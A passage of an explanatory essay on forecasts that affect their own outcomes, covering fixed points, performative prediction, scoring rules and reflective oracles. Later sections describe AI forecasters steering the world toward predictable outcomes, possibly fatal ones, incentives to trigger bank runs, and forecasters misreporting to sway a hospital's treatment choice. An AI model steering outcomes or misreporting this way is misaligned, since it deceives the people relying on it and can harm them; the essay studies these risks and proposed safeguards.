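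So the ability to defy forecasts isn't enough for free will, unless we are willing to say that the box has it. Rummens and Cuypers argue that being unpredictable isn't necessary either. Suppose someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix his shed tomorrow. You see no good reason not to, so you help him. It would be strange to say that you weren't free merely because the prediction matched your personality and reasons.

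In *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of the book that Dorst discusses, Ismael (2016) makes the more limited claim that you could adopt a policy of acting against any forecast revealed to you, and carry it out even in a world with deterministic laws. She suggests that this makes our actions free in a concrete, practical sense. Her argument is a good answer to the fear that determinism would force us to act out a forecast we had just read. It doesn't settle whether we are morally responsible for our actions, because the box can carry out the same policy and nobody would hold it morally responsible for flashing red.

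According to Rummens and Cuypers, a person who hears a forecast can, unlike the box, consider other things before deciding whether to go along with it. She might reject it because she learns that the forecaster is trying to manipulate her, or because it reveals that a biological or social influence has shaped her wishes and she no longer wants to follow them. They call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control" and conjecture that it is essential to free agency. This control is compatible with determinism, and they don't limit it to human beings, so a suitably complex machine could have it too.

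The box also doesn't refute determinism in its usual sense, because once someone has entered "green", only the red light can come on. Takács says the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", by which she means the claim that a forecaster inside the universe could in principle calculate every event in advance. The box does show that this claim is false. She thinks it removes a major obstacle to free will, though she accepts that we learn little from it about what free will is.

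Syrakos would like people to have free will that physical laws don't determine, but he finds no support for that in the paradox. He also thinks the paradox doesn't help philosophers who want to reconcile free will with determinism. In his view, the forecaster fails because a deterministic system leaves no freedom, and pressing either button makes the other light come on.

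## Finding a forecast that stays true after it is announced

A forecaster who can't keep her forecast from the agent can try to allow for the agent's reaction. She needs a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays true after the agent reacts to it, and she can look for one in four steps.

1. Estimate the response function f by announcing different forecasts at random, as the coach did with his 2,400 runners.
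2. Find every p for which f(p) = p.
3. Check how much a small error in the announced number matters, and whether correcting it would bring it closer to p.
4. If several numbers work, choose one.

When the coach forecast that 50% of the runners would go out, 74% did, so the forecast was 24 points too low. When he forecast 70%, only 58% did, so it was 12 points too high. If the share falls smoothly in between, some forecast between 50% and 70% is exactly right, and a straight line through the two results gives about 63%. The straight line is only a guess, so he should try 63% on a new group before relying on it.

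### Why a continuous response always has a solution

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, since publishing a forecast can make it false. But Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions the same year, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a public forecast can be correct even though it influences the outcome (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

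Their result requires f to be continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. For a single probability, the proof is short. Let d(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the forecast p turns out to be too low.

1. At p = 0, d equals f(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability.
2. At p = 1, d equals f(1) − 1, which can't be positive because no probability exceeds 1.
3. If d is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point.
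4. Otherwise d starts above zero and finishes below it. Since f has no jumps, neither does d, so d must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point f(p) = p.

A forecaster can use the same reasoning to find a fixed point. She first announces a forecast of 50%. If the agent then acts more than half the time, there is a fixed point above 50%. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to about a tenth of a percentage point. Each test may need hundreds of people.

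When there are more than two outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities. It may be too high for one outcome and too low for another, so we can't look for the place where a single error changes sign. With three outcomes, we can draw each forecast as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one outcome. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that sends every point of the triangle to a point of the triangle leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem works for any finite number of outcomes, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains.

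For example, suppose a restaurant offers fish, lamb and pasta. Half the time, a diner follows his tastes and picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The other half, he draws one dish at random using the forecast probabilities, then orders one of the other two with equal probability. His chance of ordering a dish with taste probability b and forecast probability p is therefore 0.5b + 0.25(1 − p). Setting this equal to p gives p = 0.4b + 0.2, so the correct forecast is 44% fish, 32% lamb and 24% pasta. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but we had to solve the equations to find it.

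### Three worked examples

In the first example, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, so the agent resists forecasts. Setting 0.9 − 0.6p equal to p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could find the stable forecast, 0.5625, by repeated correction. She announces a number, sees how often the agent acts, and announces that frequency next time. If she starts at 0.9, the agent acts 36% of the time. Announcing 0.36 then leads to a frequency of 0.684, and the next two rounds give 0.490 and 0.606. The forecasts alternate between too high and too low, and each error is 60% as large as the one before. After ten corrections she is within about 0.2 percentage points of the stable forecast.

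This works because the slope of f is −0.6. Near any fixed point, each correction multiplies the error by roughly the slope, so the forecasts converge on it if the slope is between −1 and 1. If f(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. If she instead moves only halfway towards each result, she reaches 0.5 in one step.

In the second example, a forecaster publishes the chance p that a singer will go on tour. The singer asks three friends who have read the forecast and follows the majority. Each friend independently says yes with probability p, so the chance that at least two say yes is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Setting this equal to p and factorising gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct.

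The slope at 0.5 is 1.5, so repeated correction moves the forecast away from 0.5. Starting at 0.55, the forecasts rise to 0.575, 0.611, 0.664 and 0.737, and continue towards 1. From 0.45, they fall towards 0.

In the third example, Bob's response jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 50%, so it never equals the forecast.

| Response | Correct forecasts | Slope there | Effect of repeated correction |
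|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.5625 | −0.6 | Closes in from alternate sides |
| 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0, 1.5 and 0 | Moves away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1 |
| Bob's step | None | – | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

An unstable forecast can still be a good one if the forecaster announces it only once. For the singer, a forecast of 50% is correct and one of 55% is off by only 2.5 points. In the first example, which is stable, announcing 60% instead of 56.25% makes the agent act 54% of the time, so the forecast is off by 6 points. The error of a single announcement is its distance from the fixed point multiplied by the difference between 1 and the slope. Agents that resist strongly are therefore hard to forecast even when a fixed point exists.

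### Choosing between several correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example like Merton's Last National Bank. A newspaper publishes the chance p that a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of those forecasts is correct. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and the forecast of 0.6 is unstable.

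If the newspaper announces 10%, one in ten banks like this one will fail, and if it announces 90%, nine in ten will. Both forecasts are accurate, so the editor needs another reason to choose between them. Most people would prefer 10%, since it is better for the depositors and just as honest. But by choosing it, the editor is deciding how likely a run will be as well as reporting it, and readers ought to know that. She might instead prefer the forecast closest to what would happen if the newspaper printed nothing, so that she interferes as little as possible.

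Paying the forecaster by results may affect which number she picks, and an agent that forecasts its own behaviour faces the same choice. Repeated correction also determines the number, without anyone having to choose it. An editor who starts at 55% and keeps correcting the forecast will drift down to 10%, and one who starts at 65% will drift up to 90%.

### When the response jumps

A fixed point exists even if the response jumps upwards in places, as long as higher forecasts never make the agent less likely to act. The response is at or above the forecast when p = 0 and at or below it when p = 1, so it can avoid equalling the forecast only by jumping down past it, and this agent's response never jumps down. Continuity therefore matters mainly for agents that resist the forecast by becoming less likely to act as it rises.

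Suppose the coach tries 55%, 60% and 65%, and finds that 74%, 74% and 58% of the runners go out. Turnout now seems to drop abruptly somewhere between 60% and 65%, so there may be no exactly correct forecast. But if turnout falls to 58% once the forecast reaches 62%, he can announce 62% and be off by only 4 points.

When the response jumps down past the point where it would match the forecast, it is too high just before the jump and too low just after. The two errors add up to the size of the jump, so the smaller is at most half of it. The coach's case has a 16-point drop, so the best forecast is off by at most 8 points. Bob's drop is 100 points and falls exactly in the middle of the scale, so any single forecast about him is off by at least 50 points. The best available forecast is never off by more than that, whatever the response function.

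Jumps can also come from the people who use a forecast, even if the person it describes never hears it. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a student has a 70% chance of graduating with extra help and a 55% chance without it. Any forecast below 60% is too low because it brings help, and any forecast of 60% or more is too high because it doesn't.

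Perdomo's remedy is to choose between two forecasts at random. The school's forecaster could announce a number just below 60% for one student in three and 60% for the others. A third of the students would then have a 70% chance of graduating and the rest a 55% chance, for an average of 60%, as forecast. Bob's forecaster could announce 49% half the time and 51% the other half, and Bob would act half the time.

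The random forecasts are right on average, but each one is wrong, because Bob always acts after hearing 49% and never after hearing 51%. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way. It does not cover the check a counsellor makes when she separates students at 60%, and she would find that the forecasts on either side of that line were wrong.

### Is a correct forecast the exception or the rule?

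Rummens and Cuypers say that P = f(P) has a solution only in exceptional cases. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintains that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction. They disagree partly because they consider different kinds of forecast. Rummens and Cuypers require the forecast to be 0 or 1, and the proof above doesn't apply because there are no values in between. Economists usually forecast a price, a share or a probability, which can take any value in a range.

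But "exceptional" is too strong even for yes-or-no forecasts. As with an entry in the book of life, an agent can respond in four ways, and only defiance rules out a correct forecast. Even among the two responses that depend on the forecast, one, going along with it, allows a correct forecast.

With n options, there are nⁿ possible rules for responding to a forecast, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them leave no forecast correct. For three options, that is 8 of 27 rules, or about 30%, and the proportion never exceeds 37% for any number of options. Most equations of the form P = f(P) therefore have a solution, although these figures don't measure how often people follow each rule.

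Rummens and Cuypers also argued that the forecaster has three equations but only two unknowns, A and P. One of the equations, P = g(U₀), determines what she will write. We can set it aside to ask whether a correct forecast exists, which leaves two equations in two unknowns, A = f(P) and P = A. P = g(U₀) matters when we ask whether this particular forecaster will make the correct forecast, since she may fail to even if one exists.

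The economists' case is stronger for forecasts about crowds. In the crowd whose personal thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecast that half will act is exactly right, though telling a single member that she has a 50% chance of acting would be wrong for almost every member. A pollster may therefore be able to announce a correct vote share even if she couldn't give any one voter a correct forecast of his own vote.

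Jordan was less confident than Grunberg. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), he studied public predictions in a model of an economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### When nobody knows how people will respond

A more practical objection is that forecasters don't know f and have no reason to think it is continuous. In elections, they may not even know whether it rises or falls. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes both a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards a trailing one. Published findings differ on how strong each effect is.

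Continuity is the less serious part of the objection. No experiment can distinguish a jump from a very steep slope, and the forecaster has much the same trouble with both. Suppose Bob's chance of acting falls in a straight line from 100% to zero as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. His response is continuous, and 50% is a correct forecast. But if the forecaster announces 50.4%, Bob's chance of acting is only 30%, so the fixed point is of little use unless the forecaster can locate it within a few tenths of a percentage point.

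Not knowing f is worse, though even a rough estimate can help. Suppose a forecaster believes that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p and announces 56%, but the agent resists only half as strongly as she thinks, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.3p. The agent will then act about 73% of the time, so her forecast will be off by 17 points. If she had ignored the reaction and announced 90%, the agent would have acted 63% of the time, and her forecast would have been off by 27 points.

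If the forecaster can repeat the forecast, she doesn't need to know f. Starting from 56.25%, three corrections take her to 69.6%, less than half a percentage point from the fixed point of 69.2%. This assumes that the agent responds the same way each time, but someone who has noticed that the last three forecasts were wrong may pay less attention to the fourth.

A pollster can't rerun an election, so she has to estimate how voters respond to a forecast from earlier elections or from experiments. She could calculate a fixed point for each response function that fits her data. If the fixed points all lie between 52% and 55%, it hardly matters which function is right, but if they range from 40% to 70%, she has no good reason to claim that any number will stay true once announced.

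### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a model changes the data it is meant to predict. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Applicants might learn what raises their scores and change their behaviour, so the bank would have to retrain the model on the new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form and distinguished two goals.

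A stable model is the best one for the data that people produce in response to it. If the bank retrained a stable model on that data, it would get the same model back, so it would not need to keep retraining, as Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. An optimal model has the smallest average error when we judge each model on the data it would produce. When the model is a single forecast and the error measure rewards accurate probabilities, a stable forecast is a fixed point.

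The two can differ even in a simple case. Suppose we count an act as 1 and its absence as 0, and measure error by the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The average error after announcing p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, this simplifies to 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is smallest when p is about 0.545. After hearing this optimal forecast of 54.5%, the agent acts 57.3% of the time. The stable forecast of 56.25% exactly matches the agent's chance of acting after hearing it, but its average error is slightly larger, 0.2461 instead of 0.2455. The lower forecast does better because it moves the agent's chance of acting a little further from 50%, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict.

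In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, the chance of an event is always one percentage point higher than a forecast of 50% or less, and one point lower than a forecast above 50%. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just above 50% is right on average, but her squared error is about 0.25, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. If she announced 0% or 100%, she would be off by one point, and her squared error would be only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a forecast can match the outcomes it produces and still be a poor one. Whether such an extreme forecast is better depends on what the forecaster is for, since it is accurate because it makes the event almost impossible or almost certain.

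### When retraining converges

Retraining works like repeated correction. If the bank's model were a single probability and it minimised squared error, each round of training would set the new forecast to the frequency in the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a stable model at a steady rate under certain conditions. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, express the main condition as

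ρ = Lβ/α < 1.

L is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. β is the most that the slope of the error measure can change for each unit of change in the model or the data, and α measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. For half the squared error of a single forecast, α and β are both 1, so ρ is the largest absolute slope of f. In the first worked example, ρ is 0.6, so retraining converges.

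Retraining may not converge when ρ = 1, as the alternation between 0.9 and 0.1 illustrates. It also slows as ρ approaches 1: reducing an error to a hundredth of its size takes about 10 rounds when ρ is 0.6 and about 460 when it is 0.99. A developer could lower ρ by adding a penalty that increases α, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the stable models worth having.

They also proved that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. Both problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from models with many adjustable numbers. If the forecast is a single probability and the response is continuous, the halving search works however steep the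 response is.

This result is compatible with Perdomo's 2025 paper, which gives a fast method that works for any response, including one that jumps, because the two papers address different problems. Anagnostides and colleagues look for one fixed model, which can change any part of the data. Perdomo lets the forecaster choose at random among many models, and his forecasts can change only the outcomes, not the information about people that goes into the model.

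His method builds its forecasts from a record of past errors. In each round, the program looks for a number at which those errors balance, giving more weight to errors on similar forecasts. It announces that number and records the result. If no number balances the errors, it announces 0 or 1, depending on their direction. At the end, the forecaster keeps the rules from every round and picks one at random whenever she needs a forecast. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. For Bob, the program would end up announcing numbers close to 50%, some just below and some just above.

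### Reflective oracles

Random answers also help when a program consults a forecast of its own output and does the opposite. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to settle. A reflective oracle, introduced by Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if they are equal.

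*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a "liar" program that checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

Let t be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − t.

- If t is less than one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes. But then t would be 1.
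- If t is more than one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no. But then t would be 0.
- If t is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so the oracle has to answer this question by tossing a fair coin.

The program still does the opposite of every answer it gets, just as the two-light box does. The oracle avoids error because its answer is about a probability, and when the probability is exactly one half, either answer is acceptable. Consulting the oracle beforehand would therefore not help anyone predict the program's next output.

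Bob could defeat a forecast of 50% because he saw the number, whereas the liar program gets only a yes or a no. It could narrow down its own probability by asking about other values of p. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the random answers prevent it from finding the exact value. A program therefore can't change its behaviour abruptly at an exact value of its own probability, as Bob does.

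The oracle must answer questions about every such program at once, and its answers about one program affect how others behave. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a consistent set of answers exists, using another fixed-point argument. Some programs never produce output, and the oracle may divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle that leaves such programs out of its predictions. However, it requires all the agents that use it to start from the same assumptions about the world, and it limits how many questions they can ask before each action.

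Nobody can build an exact reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that an ordinary program can approximate one by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right probabilities. But in general, nobody can be sure how close the guesses are, so an agent with a deadline might have to act on one that is still wrong.

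## Rewarding forecasters and deciding what to publish

A forecaster who can find a fixed point may still earn a higher reward by announcing a different number. Most schemes for paying forecasters and most methods of training forecasting programs reward accuracy. When the agent hears the forecast, the forecaster can be more accurate by choosing a number that makes the agent easier to predict.

### Paying for accuracy

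A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment according to her forecast and what then happens. A common rule uses squared error. If she announces a chance of p, her penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose her forecast can't affect the event, which might be tomorrow's rain, and she believes its chance is q. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

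The first part, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is one half, and she can't change it. The second part, (p − q)², is the penalty added by announcing a number she doesn't believe. If she thinks rain is 70% likely, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying either 50% or 90%. A rule is proper if no other report beats the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

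If the event is the act of an agent who hears the forecast, its chance is f(p), and the expected penalty becomes

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

Both parts now depend on p. Announcing a fixed point makes the second part zero, but another number may reduce the first part by more than it adds to the second. That is why a forecast of 54.5% did slightly better than the fixed point, 56.25%, in the earlier example with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. For that agent, the two parts are:

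- Unpredictability: (0.9 − 0.6p)(0.1 + 0.6p) = 0.09 + 0.48p − 0.36p²
- Misreporting: (1.6p − 0.9)² = 0.81 − 2.88p + 2.56p²

They add up to 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is smallest where its slope, −2.4 + 4.4p, is zero. That gives p = 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545.

| Report | True chance | Unpredictability | Misreporting | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 (fixed point) | 0.5625 | 0.24609 | 0 | 0.24609 |
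| 0.545 (best paid) | 0.573 | 0.24471 | 0.00074 | 0.24545 |

If a client pays the forecaster $100 minus $100 for each unit of penalty, she earns about six cents more by announcing 54.5%. That would tempt few people, but a program trained to minimise the expected penalty, including the effect of its own reports, would end up announcing 54.5%.

### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general condition for the best-paid report. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, it reduces to

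p − f(p) = s(p − ½),

where s is the slope of f at p. Unless the forecaster does best by announcing 0 or 1, her report is therefore honest only if the slope there is zero or the report is exactly 50%. Other proper scoring rules don't avoid the problem. For any strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is an agent with a mild response and a single fixed point for which some other report pays better. They also prove that if nature draws a smooth response function at random, under fairly weak conditions, the best-paid report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

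The error can be much larger when people follow forecasts. If f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, the fixed point is 70%, but the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting 80%, after which 72.5% of people act. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the fixed point is 60%, but the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100%, after which 80% of people act.

The same paper shows that, under squared error, the gap between the best-paid report and the true chance is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If raising a forecast by 10 points never changes the agent's chance by more than one point, the gap can't exceed 5 points. A client who knows the forecaster has little influence can therefore use an ordinary scoring rule without much worry.

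With more outcomes, the errors were often substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated responses with five possible outcomes. On average, the forecast with the highest reward was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the same as getting two of the five probabilities wrong by 7 percentage points each.

A more serious problem appears in their example of the newspaper and the bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if announced. If the newspaper's forecaster honestly announces 10% or 90%, her expected penalty is 0.09. If she announces that a run is certain, one follows 94.6% of the time, and her expected penalty is only 0.054, lower than for any other report. Paying her for accuracy would therefore give her an incentive to start bank runs.

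### Changing the payment

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a client who knows a limit on the slope of f can design a scoring rule that brings the best-paid report as close to the truth as the client likes. But they prove that the stakes must vary enormously under any rule with this guarantee. The client might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one half. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

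Another approach is to penalize the forecaster only for misreporting. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that correct forecasts score best if the client uses an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the chance it produces. For a yes-or-no event, this takes at least two independent outcomes after the same forecast. For example, a coach could announce the same forecast p to two similar runners and record 1 for each who goes out and 0 for each who doesn't. If the results are y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − f(p))² on average, where f(p) is the chance that a runner goes out after hearing p. The expected penalty is therefore zero only at a fixed point, where p = f(p). An election happens only once, so a pollster can't be scored this way.

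A developer can also train a forecasting program so that each adjustment treats people's latest behaviour as given and ignores how the next forecast will change it. Repeatedly correcting a forecast works the same way, so any forecast it settles on is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues find that a prediction market also ends up near a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price.

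In the bank example, though, both methods accept a forecast of 90% as readily as one of 10%. They remove the reward for starting a run without giving anyone a reason to prevent one.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event under each of several conditions. Boeken and colleagues use an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecaster predicts many infections, the government imposes social distancing and few people are infected. If she predicts few, the government does nothing and many people are infected. Either forecast would be wrong, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

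This works because the government's decision is the only route by which the forecast affects infections. If people also read the forecast and stay at home of their own accord, the forecaster has to include that in her conditions too. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only which things influence which, and not how, can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if her conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

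Conditional forecasts help less when the event is the reader's own decision. In the pandemic, the forecaster can condition on the government decision that comes between the forecast and the infections. When Bob reads a forecast of his own decision and does the opposite, there is no intermediate step to condition on.

When a forecast can affect its own outcome, the forecaster also has a new way to mislead. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital asks for a single number and rewards accuracy, the forecaster does best by answering exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying.

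Suppose the hospital asks for two forecasts instead, one with extra care and one without. If the forecaster is truthful, her expected penalty is 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it, because an outcome with a 20% chance is harder to predict than one with a 90% chance. She therefore expects a smaller penalty if the hospital withholds the care. She can make this happen by falsely stating that the care would raise the chance of death above 90%. The hospital then doesn't give the care, so nobody finds out that her forecast was false.

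### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each according to how much better she does than the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's penalty minus her own. If the outcome becomes easier to predict, both penalties fall equally and neither forecaster gains. This removes the reward for steering the hospital's decision.

The hospital also needs a rule for combining the forecasts, such as taking the more favourable forecast for each treatment and then picking the treatment that looks better. If one forecaster states that 95% of patients will die with extra care and the other truthfully says 20%, the hospital gives the extra care. The first forecaster's expected penalty is 0.7225 and the second's is 0.16, so the first loses 0.5625 to the second. Two lying forecasters wouldn't be in equilibrium, because either could gain by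 telling the truth.

Hudson proves that under this arrangement the hospital always picks the treatment it would prefer if it knew the truth. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive rules of this kind can give forecasters an incentive to be honest. The hospital doesn't have to put a value on each outcome, as it would if it paid the forecaster according to how good the outcome was.

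The proofs assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each responds as well as possible to the others. The hospital must also keep to its rule when the forecasters disagree, even though this means ignoring one forecast for each treatment. The forecasters have only a weak reason to be accurate about treatments the hospital rejects, although Hudson shows that choosing treatments partly at random strengthens it. Because the scores always add up to zero, competition can't protect against two forecasters who both want the same outcome for reasons other than the score.

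The conditions also have to be specific enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant he would enjoy most, the forecast can still influence what he orders there.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Programs trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but their forecasts across all actions became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising. The competing forecasters were copies of one program, so the simulation provides little evidence about rivals with very different information.

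### When an AI forecaster chooses the future

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting system designed to be as accurate as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists some of the resulting problems. People act on the system's predictions, so shares rise when it predicts a rise and fall when it predicts a fall. The system also nudges the world towards being more predictable.

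*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same danger in an AI model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If any of several forecasts would come true once made, the model has to choose one, and it may favour the future that is easiest to predict. That future could be one in which people have died, because the paper points out that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

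If people refused to go along with forecasts of disaster, the model would have an incentive to look for predictable futures that merely seem good to whoever reads the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a forecast of an obviously bad outcome can come true if each person does best by acting on it. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run is right to withdraw her money, although everyone would be better off if nobody did.

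A model could end up in this position without anyone intending it. Hudson suggests that a program might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, that companies might keep whichever forecasting system has the best record, or that a program trained only on historical data might start to steer outcomes once its answers affect them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to Demski's story, adds a way that involves no search. If people keep asking the same question, and each answer accounts for how they reacted to the last one, the answers can drift to a fixed point that nobody chose.

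The reply is to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people ask for forecasts in order to use them, so the answer would describe a situation they aren't in. A depositor who reads that her bank has a 2% chance of failing if everyone ignores the forecast still doesn't know how safe her money is.

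### A disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster that has no stake in the effects of its answers. The design has four main parts.

1. Before training, software rewrites most of the text as records of who claimed what. A statement in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ becomes evidence that the society made the statement. This should lead the program to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
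2. The program learns to estimate the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and some broad starting assumptions. The developers may not adjust it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happens after people see its answers. They may add those events to the data for a later version.
3. The program also learns to estimate what would happen if a particular answer were announced. This gives the developers the response function without rewarding the program for any particular answer.
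4. Separate code, which people can inspect, uses those estimates to look for a fixed point. If there are several, the code chooses by written criteria, such as safety. If there are none, it can pick the number with the smallest error. It withholds an answer if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues define this indifference by a test. Training should go the same way if we swap future outcomes that were equally likely on the starting assumptions, such as heads and tails on a coin not yet tossed. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the number to +10 from both sides, because swapping up and down turns +10 into −10. But the test doesn't rule out steering the number to zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged.

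Their main safety result concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors, and it has the form

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To take invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small but don't measure either, so how reassuring the result is depends on how convincing their arguments are.

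They consider the objection that any capable program trained to reduce its errors will learn to influence the world. They reply that nothing in training rewards it for doing so. A program could still acquire goals by accident, but it would then have to consistently underestimate the risk of harm across many questions, and they expect very few programs to do that. They also accept that a program might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

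The researchers acknowledge that outsiders would have difficulty testing whether training meets the indifference requirement. The safety result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors influencing one another. They also don't yet have a complete method for rewriting the training text.

This design still requires a choice between correct forecasts, but people write the criteria instead of leaving the choice to the predictor. Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the system report a range, selected by a fixed mathematical rule. The range stays correct even if readers narrow it down and act on only part of it. Under a further assumption about how people respond, it runs from the chance of the event when nobody hears a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. If 20% of banks like the one in the newspaper example would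 suffer a run without a forecast, the range would be 10% to 20%.

That is a sensible answer for the bank, but the range leaves out the other self-fulfilling forecast, 90%. Heitzig offers a wider range that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but it would tell depositors very little. Rewarding forecasters for ranges is also difficult, because the usual scoring rules don't work well for them.

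### How good AI forecasters have become

These problems matter more now that AI systems forecast well. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The economist and journalist Tim Harford reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (October 2026) that the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, the typical superforecaster 68.9, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and language models without special tuning just over 61.

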